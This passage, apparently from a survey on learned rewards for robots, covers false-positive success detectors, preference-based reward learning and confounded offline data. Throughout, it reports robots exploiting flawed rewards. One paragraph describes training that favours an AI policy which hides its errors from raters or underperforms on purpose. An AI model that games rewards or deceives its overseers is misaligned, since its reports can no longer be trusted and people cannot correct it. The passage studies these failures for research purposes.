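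Huang and colleagues argue that a false positive does more damage than a missed success. They treat a reward for partial progress as an estimate of future return, and show that overestimates can raise their upper bound on the agent's loss, while underestimates leave it unchanged. In the cup task, an arm that isn't rewarded for grasping the cup can still earn a reward for putting it on the shelf, but a reward given in the wrong place encourages the arm to return there.

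They tested this with an artificial detector that had access to the right answers. One version left out rewards for some of the intermediate goals. The other rewarded all of them but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at some wrong locations. The false positives lowered the final scores more than the missing rewards did. This comparison is rough because the error rate was a share of the rewards in the first version and a share of the map in the second, so equal percentages may not mean equal numbers of mistakes.

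To see where false positives come from, Huang and colleagues took clips that matched their instructions and changed one or the other so that they no longer matched. They played the clip backwards, put "do not" in front of the instruction, swapped the order of two joined clips, or showed only the first of two required actions. The similarity scores stayed high. An agent told to pick up a tool and then repair a machine could therefore collect much of its reward by only picking up the tool. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents earned rewards across large areas of the map, including for falling off cliffs.

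The remedy, called BiMI, is a yes-or-no reward that the agent can earn only once per instruction. The designer collects examples of real success and sets a threshold $\hat q$ that most of them pass. A further term reduces the reward for instructions that seem fulfilled too often:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf 1[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - p,\ 0\big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which the detector marked this instruction as fulfilled. If it marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled on 60% of steps, the reward for fulfilling that instruction is now only 0.4.

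Giving the reward only once would make hovering less attractive in the cup task. The chance of at least one false positive in ten steps is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, so the arm would earn 0.65 on average from hovering instead of 1.0, slightly less than the 0.7 for finishing immediately. Over twelve steps, however, the average rises to 0.72, so the rule limits the gain from false positives but doesn't always make finishing the better choice.

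The table gives scores for one of the two language rewards that Huang and colleagues tested. The exploration bonus is a separate reward for seeing something new.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid (navigation) | Crafter (survival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Language reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Language reward with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
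| Language reward and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Language reward with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The uncorrected language reward was worse than none in all three settings. BiMI tripled that reward's Minigrid score, but the exploration bonus alone did almost as well there as the two combined. In Crafter, every agent with the language reward did worse than one without it. The corrected reward added a clear benefit only in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

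### Teaching a reward model what failure looks like

Robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations, so a reward model trained on them has few failures to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure by editing successful ones. For example, they took a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, changed the instruction to cleaning the pot, and gave the video the lowest score. They also cut videos short to show unfinished attempts. Their models learned to score whole attempts from 1 to 5.

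Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes with human-checked scores. The larger of their own two models had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. The smaller was off by 0.85 points on average, and by 1.45 without the artificial failures. These averages treat scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low, although the two do different amounts of harm in training.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that robots learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no reward, which seems to contradict the case for BiMI. The timing of the reward may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues score each attempt once, at the end, so the robot can't collect a partial score repeatedly. With the similarity rewards that Huang and colleagues criticised, the robot could collect rewards throughout the episode.

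*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also used real failures. Failed attempts are hard to score frame by frame, but it is easy to see that a success is better than a failure at the same task. The model therefore learns to pick the better of two videos as well as to estimate progress. Some pairs include a video of a different task, which counts as zero progress, or a video that rewinds partway, where progress falls during the rewind. These examples target two of the mistakes that Huang and colleagues found: rewarding a similar-looking task and ignoring the direction of time.

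The training set contains over a million recordings. On new scenes, adding failed attempts raised the model's agreement with the correct ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts from 0.54 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Training on progress alone had given 0.31.

### Withholding the reward when in doubt

More training data can't cover every strange position a learning robot gets into. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore withholds the reward unless the robot's behaviour clearly resembles a successful attempt.

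Their program cuts one video of a success into short overlapping clips and gives each clip a progress value between 0 and 1 based on its position in the video. During training, it finds the clip that best matches the robot's last few frames. It gives a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and the clip is further along than any point the robot has already reached. Otherwise the reward is 0, so the robot can't get more reward by staying where it is. The program sets the threshold for a strong enough match by comparing the reference clips with one another.

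Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. They applied the same rule to several reward models, giving a reward of 1 each time the model's estimate of progress reached a new high. The failed attempt received 88% as much reward as the successful one with Robometer and 50% as much with RARM. Without the confidence requirement, RARM gave the failed attempt 1.89 times as much reward as the successful one. This is a single pair of attempts, but it shows how much can depend on withholding reward.

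Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, look for disagreement instead. Their model estimates progress forwards from the starting image, $\Phi_F$, and backwards from an image of the goal, $\Phi_B$. The two tend to agree in familiar situations and diverge in unfamiliar ones. An optional check scales each update of the progress estimate by

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\alpha\left(\frac{|\Phi_B-\Phi_F|}{(\Phi_F+\Phi_B)/2}\right)^2\right)$$

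where $\alpha$ sets how strict the check is. With $\alpha = 1$, estimates of 0.75 and 0.85 give a weight of 0.98, while 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.24. Both estimates come from the same model, so a mistake that affects them equally will pass.

Tan and colleagues use potential-based shaping to turn progress into a reward, so the robot can't gain reward by staying in a state that looks nearly finished. When they rewarded raw increases in progress instead, the success rate on three real tasks fell from 85% to 41%, because robots reached a good-enough state and stopped there.

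Shaping preserves the best policy for the underlying success reward, but here the same model supplies both the shaping and that reward. The program gives a reward of 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so that the robot can train without a person watching. If the model gives 0.95 to a plug that rests on its socket without going in, the robot receives the full reward for leaving it there, and the shaping guides the robot towards that result.

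### Tests on physical robots

All four reward models have improved real robots, often within an hour or two of practice. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Tested by | Task | Before | With their reward model | With other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | Human judge 75%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 10% |
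| Lee and colleagues | Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | Human judge 90%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 45% |
| Liang and colleagues | One-stage task | 20% | 85% | RoboReward 55% |
| Liang and colleagues | Two-stage task | 20% | 70% | RoboReward 20% |
| Yang and colleagues | Hand an object from one arm to the other | 7% | 77% | Success signal only 47%, Robometer 17% |
| Yang and colleagues | Fold clothes | 7% | 83% | Success signal only 23%, Robometer 30% |
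| Tan and colleagues | Average of eight tasks | near 0% | 95% | Success signal only 68% |

Each model did best in its own developers' tests. Robometer easily beat RoboReward when Liang and colleagues compared them, but on the handover task Robometer did much worse than a plain success signal. Most of these figures come from 20 or 30 attempts. The comparison by Tan and colleagues also used two different learning algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. In their simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81% and 80%, though their method needed fewer attempts to reach them.

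A human judge still trained the arm better than RoboReward did on both of the tasks that Lee and colleagues tried.

Results were worse in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models on 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at tasks that require precise movements. Robometer recognised all 30 successes but only 6 of the failures. Robo-Dopamine recognised 29 successes and 8 failures, and SARM, the best of the earlier models, recognised 26 successes and 14 failures. Li and colleagues' own method got all 60 right, but it had the advantage of recordings from the same tasks, including failures.

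A success detector's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of failure. Tan and colleagues tested Robo-Dopamine on stacking blocks, folding shirts and clearing a desk, and it classified 93% of attempts correctly.

If Robometer's mistakes in the test by Li and colleagues were random, the surrogate correction would give a reward of 1 for a positive reading and −4 for a negative one, and the bound on the number of samples would be 25 times as high as with a perfect detector. But a detector's mistakes are unlikely to be random when failures look almost right.

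### The robot that opened the wrong drawer

Robots have learned to exploit such mistakes. Liang and colleagues found that during real-world training, RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The program then ended the attempt and recorded it as a success, which reinforced the arm's mistake.

Robometer has a similar weakness. In the *CriticHack* drawer task mentioned earlier, the robot had to open the middle drawer while the upper one stood slightly open. Training in simulation with Robometer's reward raised correct openings from 17% to 27% of attempts, but also raised wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised success by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

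The policies then ran on a physical Franka arm without further training. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8% of attempts with the starting policy, 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the simulator's signal.

*CriticHack* explains why success and failure rose together with a simplified model of training, in which the policy seeks reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour $\pi_0$. The best policy then reweights each possible attempt $\tau$ by its reward:

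$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Robometer gave correct openings an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If every attempt scored its group's average and $1/\beta$ were 2, correct openings would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, close to what happened. Attempts that barely moved anything would make up a smaller share.

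An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer one, which is little better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of all failures, and the figure for the rest was about 91%, so they lowered the overall figure by only about six percentage points.

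Robometer also uses its success estimate to end episodes during training. In a related drawer experiment, this test counted 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes, but only 73% of correct openings. These rates are close to those of the imaginary cup detector in its bad pose.

*CriticHack* proposes a check before training, in which engineers run the starting policy, sort the attempts by outcome, and compare average scores. If wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run, and a person can sort them by watching the videos. It was right in all nine studies, seven of them predicted in advance. In a stacking task with three arrangements, it identified the only one in which training increased wrong-cube stacks, from 20% to 69%. These stacks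 disappeared in the other two. The check requires someone to think of wrong-object failures as a separate group.

When training takes place in simulation, the program can correct this error. After each attempt, it puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position, renders the images again and has Robometer score those. A robot that opened the upper drawer then gets no credit, because the new images show that drawer as it was at the start. On the physical arm, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as those trained on the original Robometer reward, and wrong-drawer failures fell from 24% to 11%. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved did not work, because successful attempts often nudged the neighbouring drawers.

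## Rewards learned from preferences: the feeding robot that moved behind the head

Robometer learns partly by picking the better of two videos, and a robot's whole reward can be learned from such comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the robot and says which is better. A program then looks for a reward function that fits the person's choices, and the robot trains on that function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them the true reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

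The designer no longer has to write a formula, but each answer shows only which clip the person preferred, not why. Anything that tends to appear in the preferred clips can therefore explain the choices.

### From choices to a reward

The usual way to fit the reward is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Let $\hat r(A)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip $A$. The model gives the probability that a person prefers clip $B$:

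$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\hat r(B)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}}$$

If the predicted sums are 2 for $A$ and 3 for $B$, the predicted probability that the person picks $B$ is $e^3/(e^2+e^3)$, or about 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks $B$ and 1.31 if the person picks $A$. Training adjusts the reward network to lower the total loss. After a vote for $B$, it widens the gap between the two sums, and a gap of 2 would raise the probability of $B$ to 88%.

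Only the gap between the two sums matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. If all the clips are equally long, we therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether the reward contains a constant bonus per step. As in the cup task, such a bonus can change the best policy when episodes vary in length.

### High accuracy and failed tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how well this works under favorable conditions in three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm reaching a target, a robot feeding a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

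For each task, the researchers trained an expert controller on the true reward, then had it act at random for anywhere from none to all of the time. This produced 324 attempts of very mixed quality, which form 52,326 possible pairs. A program labelled every pair by comparing the true returns, so the labels contained no mistakes. The reward network also received all the inputs it needed to work out the true reward. The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

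| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward scored the bad policy well above the good one in all three tasks, so the bad policies did not result from a failure to optimize the learned reward.

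More comparisons helped in the feeding task, where the robot succeeded in 6% of attempts with 780 comparisons, 44% with 7,140 and 60% with all 52,326. In the scratching task, its success rate never rose above about 1%.

### Why the spoon went behind the head

Nearly every path in the feeding data approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls with the distance, $|d|$, but the network learned something close to the signed position, $d$. In a simplified version:

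| Spoon position | True reward, $-\lvert d\rvert$ | Learned reward, $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The learned reward and the intended one are identical in front of the mouth, so comparing two positions there cannot distinguish them. But the learned reward keeps rising behind the mouth, so the robot earns more by moving the spoon past the patient's head than by feeding the patient.

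The accuracy test can't reveal this because the test attempts come from the same source as the training attempts. If one test comparison in 50 involved a position behind the head and the network got all of those wrong, the network could still score 98%. The systematic error $b$ from earlier is zero in front of the mouth and $2d$ behind the head, and collecting more comparisons from the front would not change it.

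Optimisation then takes the robot to where the error is largest. The same thing happened in the reaching task, where the arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed is not part of the true reward, but it was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the network gave it a small positive weight. Suppose that weight is 0.01 and speeds in the data never exceed 10. Speed then adds at most 0.1 to the reward in the data, which is too little to reverse many comparisons, but it adds 5 when the arm spins at a speed of 500.

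Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, using a distance that is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. One large network's reward was fairly close to the true one on the training data, at 0.21, but unrelated to it on the states that its policy visited, at 0.71. A smaller network's reward was slightly further from the true one on the training data, at 0.23, but closer on the states that its own policy visited, at 0.60.

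### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and missing causes

Three more conditions can make the problem worse. The table shows how far each one pushed the policy from the training data, as estimated by *KL divergence*, which is 0 when the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as the data.

| Change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant inputs added | Scratching | 8.6 | 18.7 |
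| Irrelevant inputs added | Feeding | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Label noise added, with irrelevant inputs | Feeding | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Label noise added, without irrelevant inputs | Feeding | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Food hidden from the reward network | Feeding | 4.7 | 45.7 |

**Irrelevant inputs.** In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the motor effort. The network also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these extra inputs, and removing them all improved it greatly. Removing them didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the network needs.

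Two kinds of label noise led to far worse policies, even though the reward networks trained with them predicted new comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect labels. In one test, the simulated rater made more mistakes when two attempts were close in quality, which gave about 3% wrong labels. In the other, the rater skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad. On feeding, the noisy labels brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the training data (a distance of 0.14 instead of 0.17) but took it further away on the policy's states (0.16 instead of 0.13).

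When noise was present, more comparisons appeared to make the policies worse. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that noise averages out, especially since the Bradley-Terry model assumes mistakes of the first kind. But errors average out only where there is data, and a few wrong labels may be enough to change what the network predicts elsewhere.

**Missing causes** did the most harm of the three, at least where the results allow a comparison. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network had full inputs, and 4% when the network had no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food, so only the reward network needed that information, because the labels depended on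 where the food ended up. The fault was also visible on the training data, where the learned reward was about as far from the true reward as an unrelated one would be, but measuring that distance requires the true reward.

The scratching task failed even without these problems. A scratch counts only if the tool touches a new spot near the itch without pressing too hard, and the network never learned to combine those conditions. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a ready-made input showing whether a scratch had just happened.

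### The gripper in front of the camera

Labels from human raters can be systematically wrong. OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, using raters who watched it through a single camera. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

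Adding raters would not correct this error, because they would all watch the same misleading video. If 60% of people prefer the fake grasp to a clumsy real one, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the fake grasp a reward that is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher, however many people vote.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the general case, in which raters see only part of what happens. In one example, a program works in a computer terminal while raters read only the log. Training can favour a policy that hides its errors, because the raters then overestimate it. It can also favour a policy that performs worse in order to display its successes, because sceptical raters would otherwise underestimate it. The white lines worked for the gripper because the researchers knew what the raters were missing.

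### Wrong assumptions about the person

Every method that learns from choices needs a model of how people choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies cases where the robot is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. In the paper's example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging and high prices.

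For example, the robot might start out thinking it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy packet 1 point more than the plain one or 1 point less. A shopper who compared the two would have a 73% chance of buying the flashy packet in the first case and a 27% chance in the second. If the robot assumes the shopper made this comparison, one purchase of the flashy packet raises its belief that the shopper prefers it from 50% to 73%, and five purchases raise it to over 99%. A robot that knew the shopper had noticed only the flashy packet would stay at 50%, however many purchases it saw.

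Freedman and colleagues tested different errors of this kind on simulated grids with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. Many did no harm. If the person would make the same choice from the real options as from the assumed ones, the errors can cancel out on average. The robot did worst when it left out some of the person's real options and also assumed a better one that the person didn't have. The average loss was then 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot included all the real options but added a better one, the average loss was 0.23. In the extreme case, the person picks the best of several bad routes, but that route is the worst on the robot's list, so the robot infers that the person likes long routes through lava.

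They suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options. That makes the worst case rarer, but it would not help the peanut shopper, whose robot already assumes one option too many.

People may also neglect parts of a task, as the teacher neglected the laptop. Standard models use a single $\beta$ to measure how reliably a person chooses. To allow for neglect, Merker and colleagues replace it with a separate $\beta_i$ for each feature.

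Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how small errors in such a model affect rewards inferred from behaviour. An error in $\beta$ is harmless because the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly, but an error in the discount factor, however small, removes any useful guarantee.

Potential-based shaping explains why. Suppose one state has a potential of 1,000, another has a potential of 0, and the robot assumes that the person's discount factor is 0.99. Staying in the first state forever earns a shaping reward of −10 a step, which adds up to −1,000 after discounting. Moving to the second state and staying there earns −1,000 at once and nothing afterwards. The totals match, so the robot can't tell from the person's behaviour whether the reward contains this term. But if the real discount factor is 0.98,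 staying adds up to only −500, while moving still earns −1,000. The inferred reward may therefore contain a large preference for staying that the person never had.

This is a worst case. A robot that considered only small or simple rewards would be unlikely to infer a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, though the true reward would have to be among those that remain. They also prove similar results for errors about how actions affect the world and for small errors in the observed behaviour.

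### Wider data and better questions

The obvious remedy for the feeding robot is to add comparisons between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head. The signed reward would predict the wrong preference with near certainty, so even a few such pairs would be strong evidence against it. But it is hard to know that these comparisons are missing.

The robot's own training could supply data from the situations where the reward is wrong, since the policy tends to end up in them. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test. They took ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old attempts, retrained the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward still predicted comparisons well, but the policies trained on it were still poor.

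They also tried to keep the policies near the training data by penalising behaviour that a classifier, trained beforehand and then frozen, labelled as unfamiliar. The policies got worse, apparently because the penalty gave them a second flawed score to exploit. Uesato and colleagues had the same trouble with their tampering detector.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for better questions to ask about a fixed set of recordings. In half of their six grid tasks, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Successful agents walk to the goal and stop, so still water predicts success. A reward model that relies on still water instead of the goal rewards the agent for standing still anywhere.

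Their method, IMPEC, picks the recording whose rank would be most informative for the reward model and inserts it into a sorted list through pairwise comparisons. Sorting 100 recordings takes roughly 530 comparisons and gives the order of all 4,950 pairs. On a task with lava, agents trained this way had an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for randomly chosen comparisons and 13.3 for a method that picks one informative pair at a time. The random method's results varied widely because it learned the right goal in some runs and the wrong one in others.

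IMPEC clearly beat the usual method in four of the six tasks, but with only five runs each, the statistical evidence is modest. Chen and colleagues also warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to wrong answers. One mistake can put a recording in the wrong part of the list and mislabel many pairs at once. If no recording shows an agent standing still away from the goal, no set of questions can distinguish the water from the goal, just as no test on dirt and grass could reveal Alice's weight for lava.

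### Asking for the reason

People who explain a choice can supply information that the comparison leaves out. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task the larger cube always had the same colour, so colour predicted the right choice as well as size did. The researchers then swapped the cubes' colours.

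Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason such as "the cube is larger" to each comparison. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, $\psi$, and the reward network turns each attempt into another list, $\phi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

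Suppose the first number stands for size and the second for colour. A reason of (1, 0) would then split an attempt of (3, 2) into (3, 0) and a remainder of (0, 2). Training requires the first part to explain the person's choice. In the stricter version of the method, the remainder must also contribute the same reward to both attempts.

The table shows how often the stricter version and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, using camera images, ranked the right attempt at picking up a cube higher.

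| Training data | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task | 83% | 17% |
| Comparisons, two tasks | 87% | 17% |
| Comparisons, four tasks | 87% | 53% |
| Comparisons with reasons, two tasks | 98% | 71% |
| Comparisons with reasons, four tasks | 98% | 96% |

An accuracy of 17% is much worse than guessing, so the ordinary model was mostly following colour. Wider data helped somewhat. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two, which made colour a less reliable guide.

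Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, using object positions as inputs instead of images. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely improved how well the ordinary model did after the swap. With reasons, accuracy on the picking task rose from 82% at 1,000 comparisons to 91% at 2,000. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy was 78%, against 54% for an ordinary model with none. But a program wrote all of these reasons, and every one was correct. People may give the wrong reason or leave out part of it.

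### What physical robots add

Tests on real arms so far cover parts of this problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a robot that learned by imitation to pull a book from a shelf. It had to pull vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations, a white background usually went with the horizontal pull. Against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. Success rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations behind the failures and rebalanced the data. The robot learned no reward, but the mistake is the same as with the coloured cubes, and more balanced data helped in both cases.

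*GIFT* (2026) used a language model to infer the intention behind demonstrations on a Franka arm. On new objects, rewards based on the inferred intention matched people's preferences better than rewards based on visual features. For example, the system packed modelling clay correctly because it was an art supply.

Merker and colleagues tested targeted comparisons with 12 people in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Aiming the questions at neglected features improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature to focus on. Doing both helped more than the sum of the separate effects. But when people focus on one feature, their answers contain no information about how to weigh it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward improved over the first few focused questions and then got worse.

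The participants watched simulated movements, although the researchers also had a real Franka arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. Running arbitrary movements on a real arm is unsafe, but a safety filter would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare. A reward model trained on those comparisons would have the same problem as the feeding robot's, because its training data would contain no examples of the behaviour for which a low score matters most.

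*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) reports this pattern in three leading reward models for robots. The models gave high scores to unsafe contact, clumsy work and shortcuts that only looked like success, all of which human judges would penalise. Including even a modest number of real examples of bad behaviour in the training data reduced these false positives. For the feeding robot, a mannequin would be enough to record an example of the spoon passing behind the head.

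## Learning from another operator's records: hidden factors that affect both action and reward

Testing movements on a physical robot is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers often train robots on records of another operator. The operator may be a person with a remote control, an older program or a robot with better sensors. The records list the states, the operator's actions and the rewards. A robot can learn the wrong values from these records even if every recorded reward is correct, because the operator may have acted on information that nobody recorded.

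### A floor that is sometimes slippery

A walking robot can take a long step or a short one. The floor's grip is good or bad with equal probability, independently at each step. A long step earns 1 on good grip and −1 on bad grip, where the robot slips. A short step always earns 0.2. The robot can't feel the grip, so a long step earns it 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on average, and it should take short steps.

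Suppose first that the operator can't feel the grip either and chooses steps by tossing a coin. The recorded long steps then earn 1 about half the time and −1 the other half. This is reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, and it averages out over many steps. The average reward over 100 recorded long steps is above 0.2 only about 2% of the time.

Now suppose the operator feels the grip and takes long steps only when it is good. In the records, every long step earned 1 and every short step earned 0.2. A robot that chooses actions by these averages takes long steps everywhere and earns 0 a step instead of 0.2. More records wouldn't change the averages, and variance reduction wouldn't help because the recorded rewards for each action don't vary.

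Grip affects the reward in both cases, but it is a confounder only in the second, where it also affects the recorded actions. Write $u$ for the hidden factor. The average reward in the records is

$$\mathbb E[r\mid s,a]=\sum_u P(u\mid s,a)\,r(s,a,u)$$

whereas the robot's own average, if it takes action $a$ without access to $u$, is

$$\mathbb E[r\mid s,do(a)]=\sum_u P(u\mid s)\,r(s,a,u)$$

The notation $do(a)$ comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone sets the action regardless of $u$. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) describes confounding as the gap between these two quantities. The formulas weight the same rewards differently because grip is good on all of the recorded long steps but on only half of the robot's. The resulting systematic error is 1.0 for long steps and 0 for short ones,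 which is enough to reverse their ranking.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives a driving example in which unrecorded road or weather conditions affect both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident. If drivers brake hard mostly on ice, braking can look dangerous in the records. Unlike the misleading cube colours in the preference experiments, which were among the reward model's inputs, the ice is not recorded in the data.

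### A robot in a hallway

In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li and colleagues study this problem over many steps using a *confounded Markov decision process*. At each step, the environment draws a hidden factor $u$. The operator chooses an action based on the state and $u$, and the state, action and $u$ together determine the reward and the next state. The learner gets records of the states, actions and rewards, but not of $u$. It has to find a policy for the same environment that depends only on the state.

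In one example, a robot has to walk ten places along a hallway. When it is stable, a small step moves it forward and keeps it stable, while a big step leaves it in place and tips it off balance. When it is unstable, the step that restores its balance is equally likely to be small or big, and only the operator knows which. The right step also moves the robot forward and gives a reward of 1, while the wrong one leaves it unstable and gives a reward of -1.

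A competent operator deliberately tips the robot off balance and then catches it. Li and colleagues compare this to the controlled falling of human walking. Without the operator's information, the robot does best by taking small steps and staying stable. The table gives the expected return from the start of the hallway.

| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| True values for the robot | 5.0 | 5.5 |
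| Competent operator's records | 10 | 10 |
| Incompetent operator's records | −23 | −42 |

(The reward formula printed in the paper gives 1 for every steady step. The published true values instead match a reward of 0.5 for each steady step except the last, which earns 1.)

The competent operator recovers from either posture, so posture seems not to matter. The incompetent operator always takes the wrong step when the robot is unstable. Stability even looks harmful in that operator's records, probably because the robot was stable mainly at the start of an episode, when nearly all the losses were still to come.

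Li and colleagues wanted to use values estimated from records as potentials for reward shaping. With the true values as potentials, the robot would get a bonus of 0.5 for regaining its balance. The competent operator's values would give no bonus, and the incompetent operator's would impose a penalty of 19. By the shaping theorem, neither can change the best policy, but a penalty of 19 makes that policy much harder to find.

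### Setting limits on the reward

The records don't determine what a long step is worth, but they do limit it. Take all the occasions on which the operator was in state $s$, and separate those where the operator chose $a$ from those where the operator chose something else:

$$\mathbb E[r\mid s,do(a)] = P(a\mid s)\,\tilde r(s,a) + P(\neg a\mid s)\,\mathbb E[r_a\mid s,\neg a]$$

Here $\tilde r(s,a)$ is the average recorded reward, and $r_a$ is the reward that $a$ would have earned. The learner can estimate everything except the last term, which concerns an action that the operator didn't take. If all rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, however, that term does too. Therefore

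$$P(a\mid s)\,\tilde r + P(\neg a\mid s)\,r_{\min}\;\le\;\mathbb E[r\mid s,do(a)]\;\le\;P(a\mid s)\,\tilde r + P(\neg a\mid s)\,r_{\max}$$

Li and colleagues take this approach from the economist Charles Manski and use the upper limit.

On the slippery floor, the operator takes each kind of step half the time, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The limits on the true average reward for long steps are 0.5 × 1.0 ± 0.5, or 0 to 1. For short steps, they are 0.5 × 0.2 ± 0.5, or −0.4 to 0.6. The true averages, 0 for long steps and 0.2 for short steps, are within these limits.

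The ranges overlap, so they don't show which step is better. Long steps have higher upper and lower limits, so an optimistic robot and a cautious one would both choose them. The cautious robot is guaranteed an average of at least 0, and its actual average is 0.

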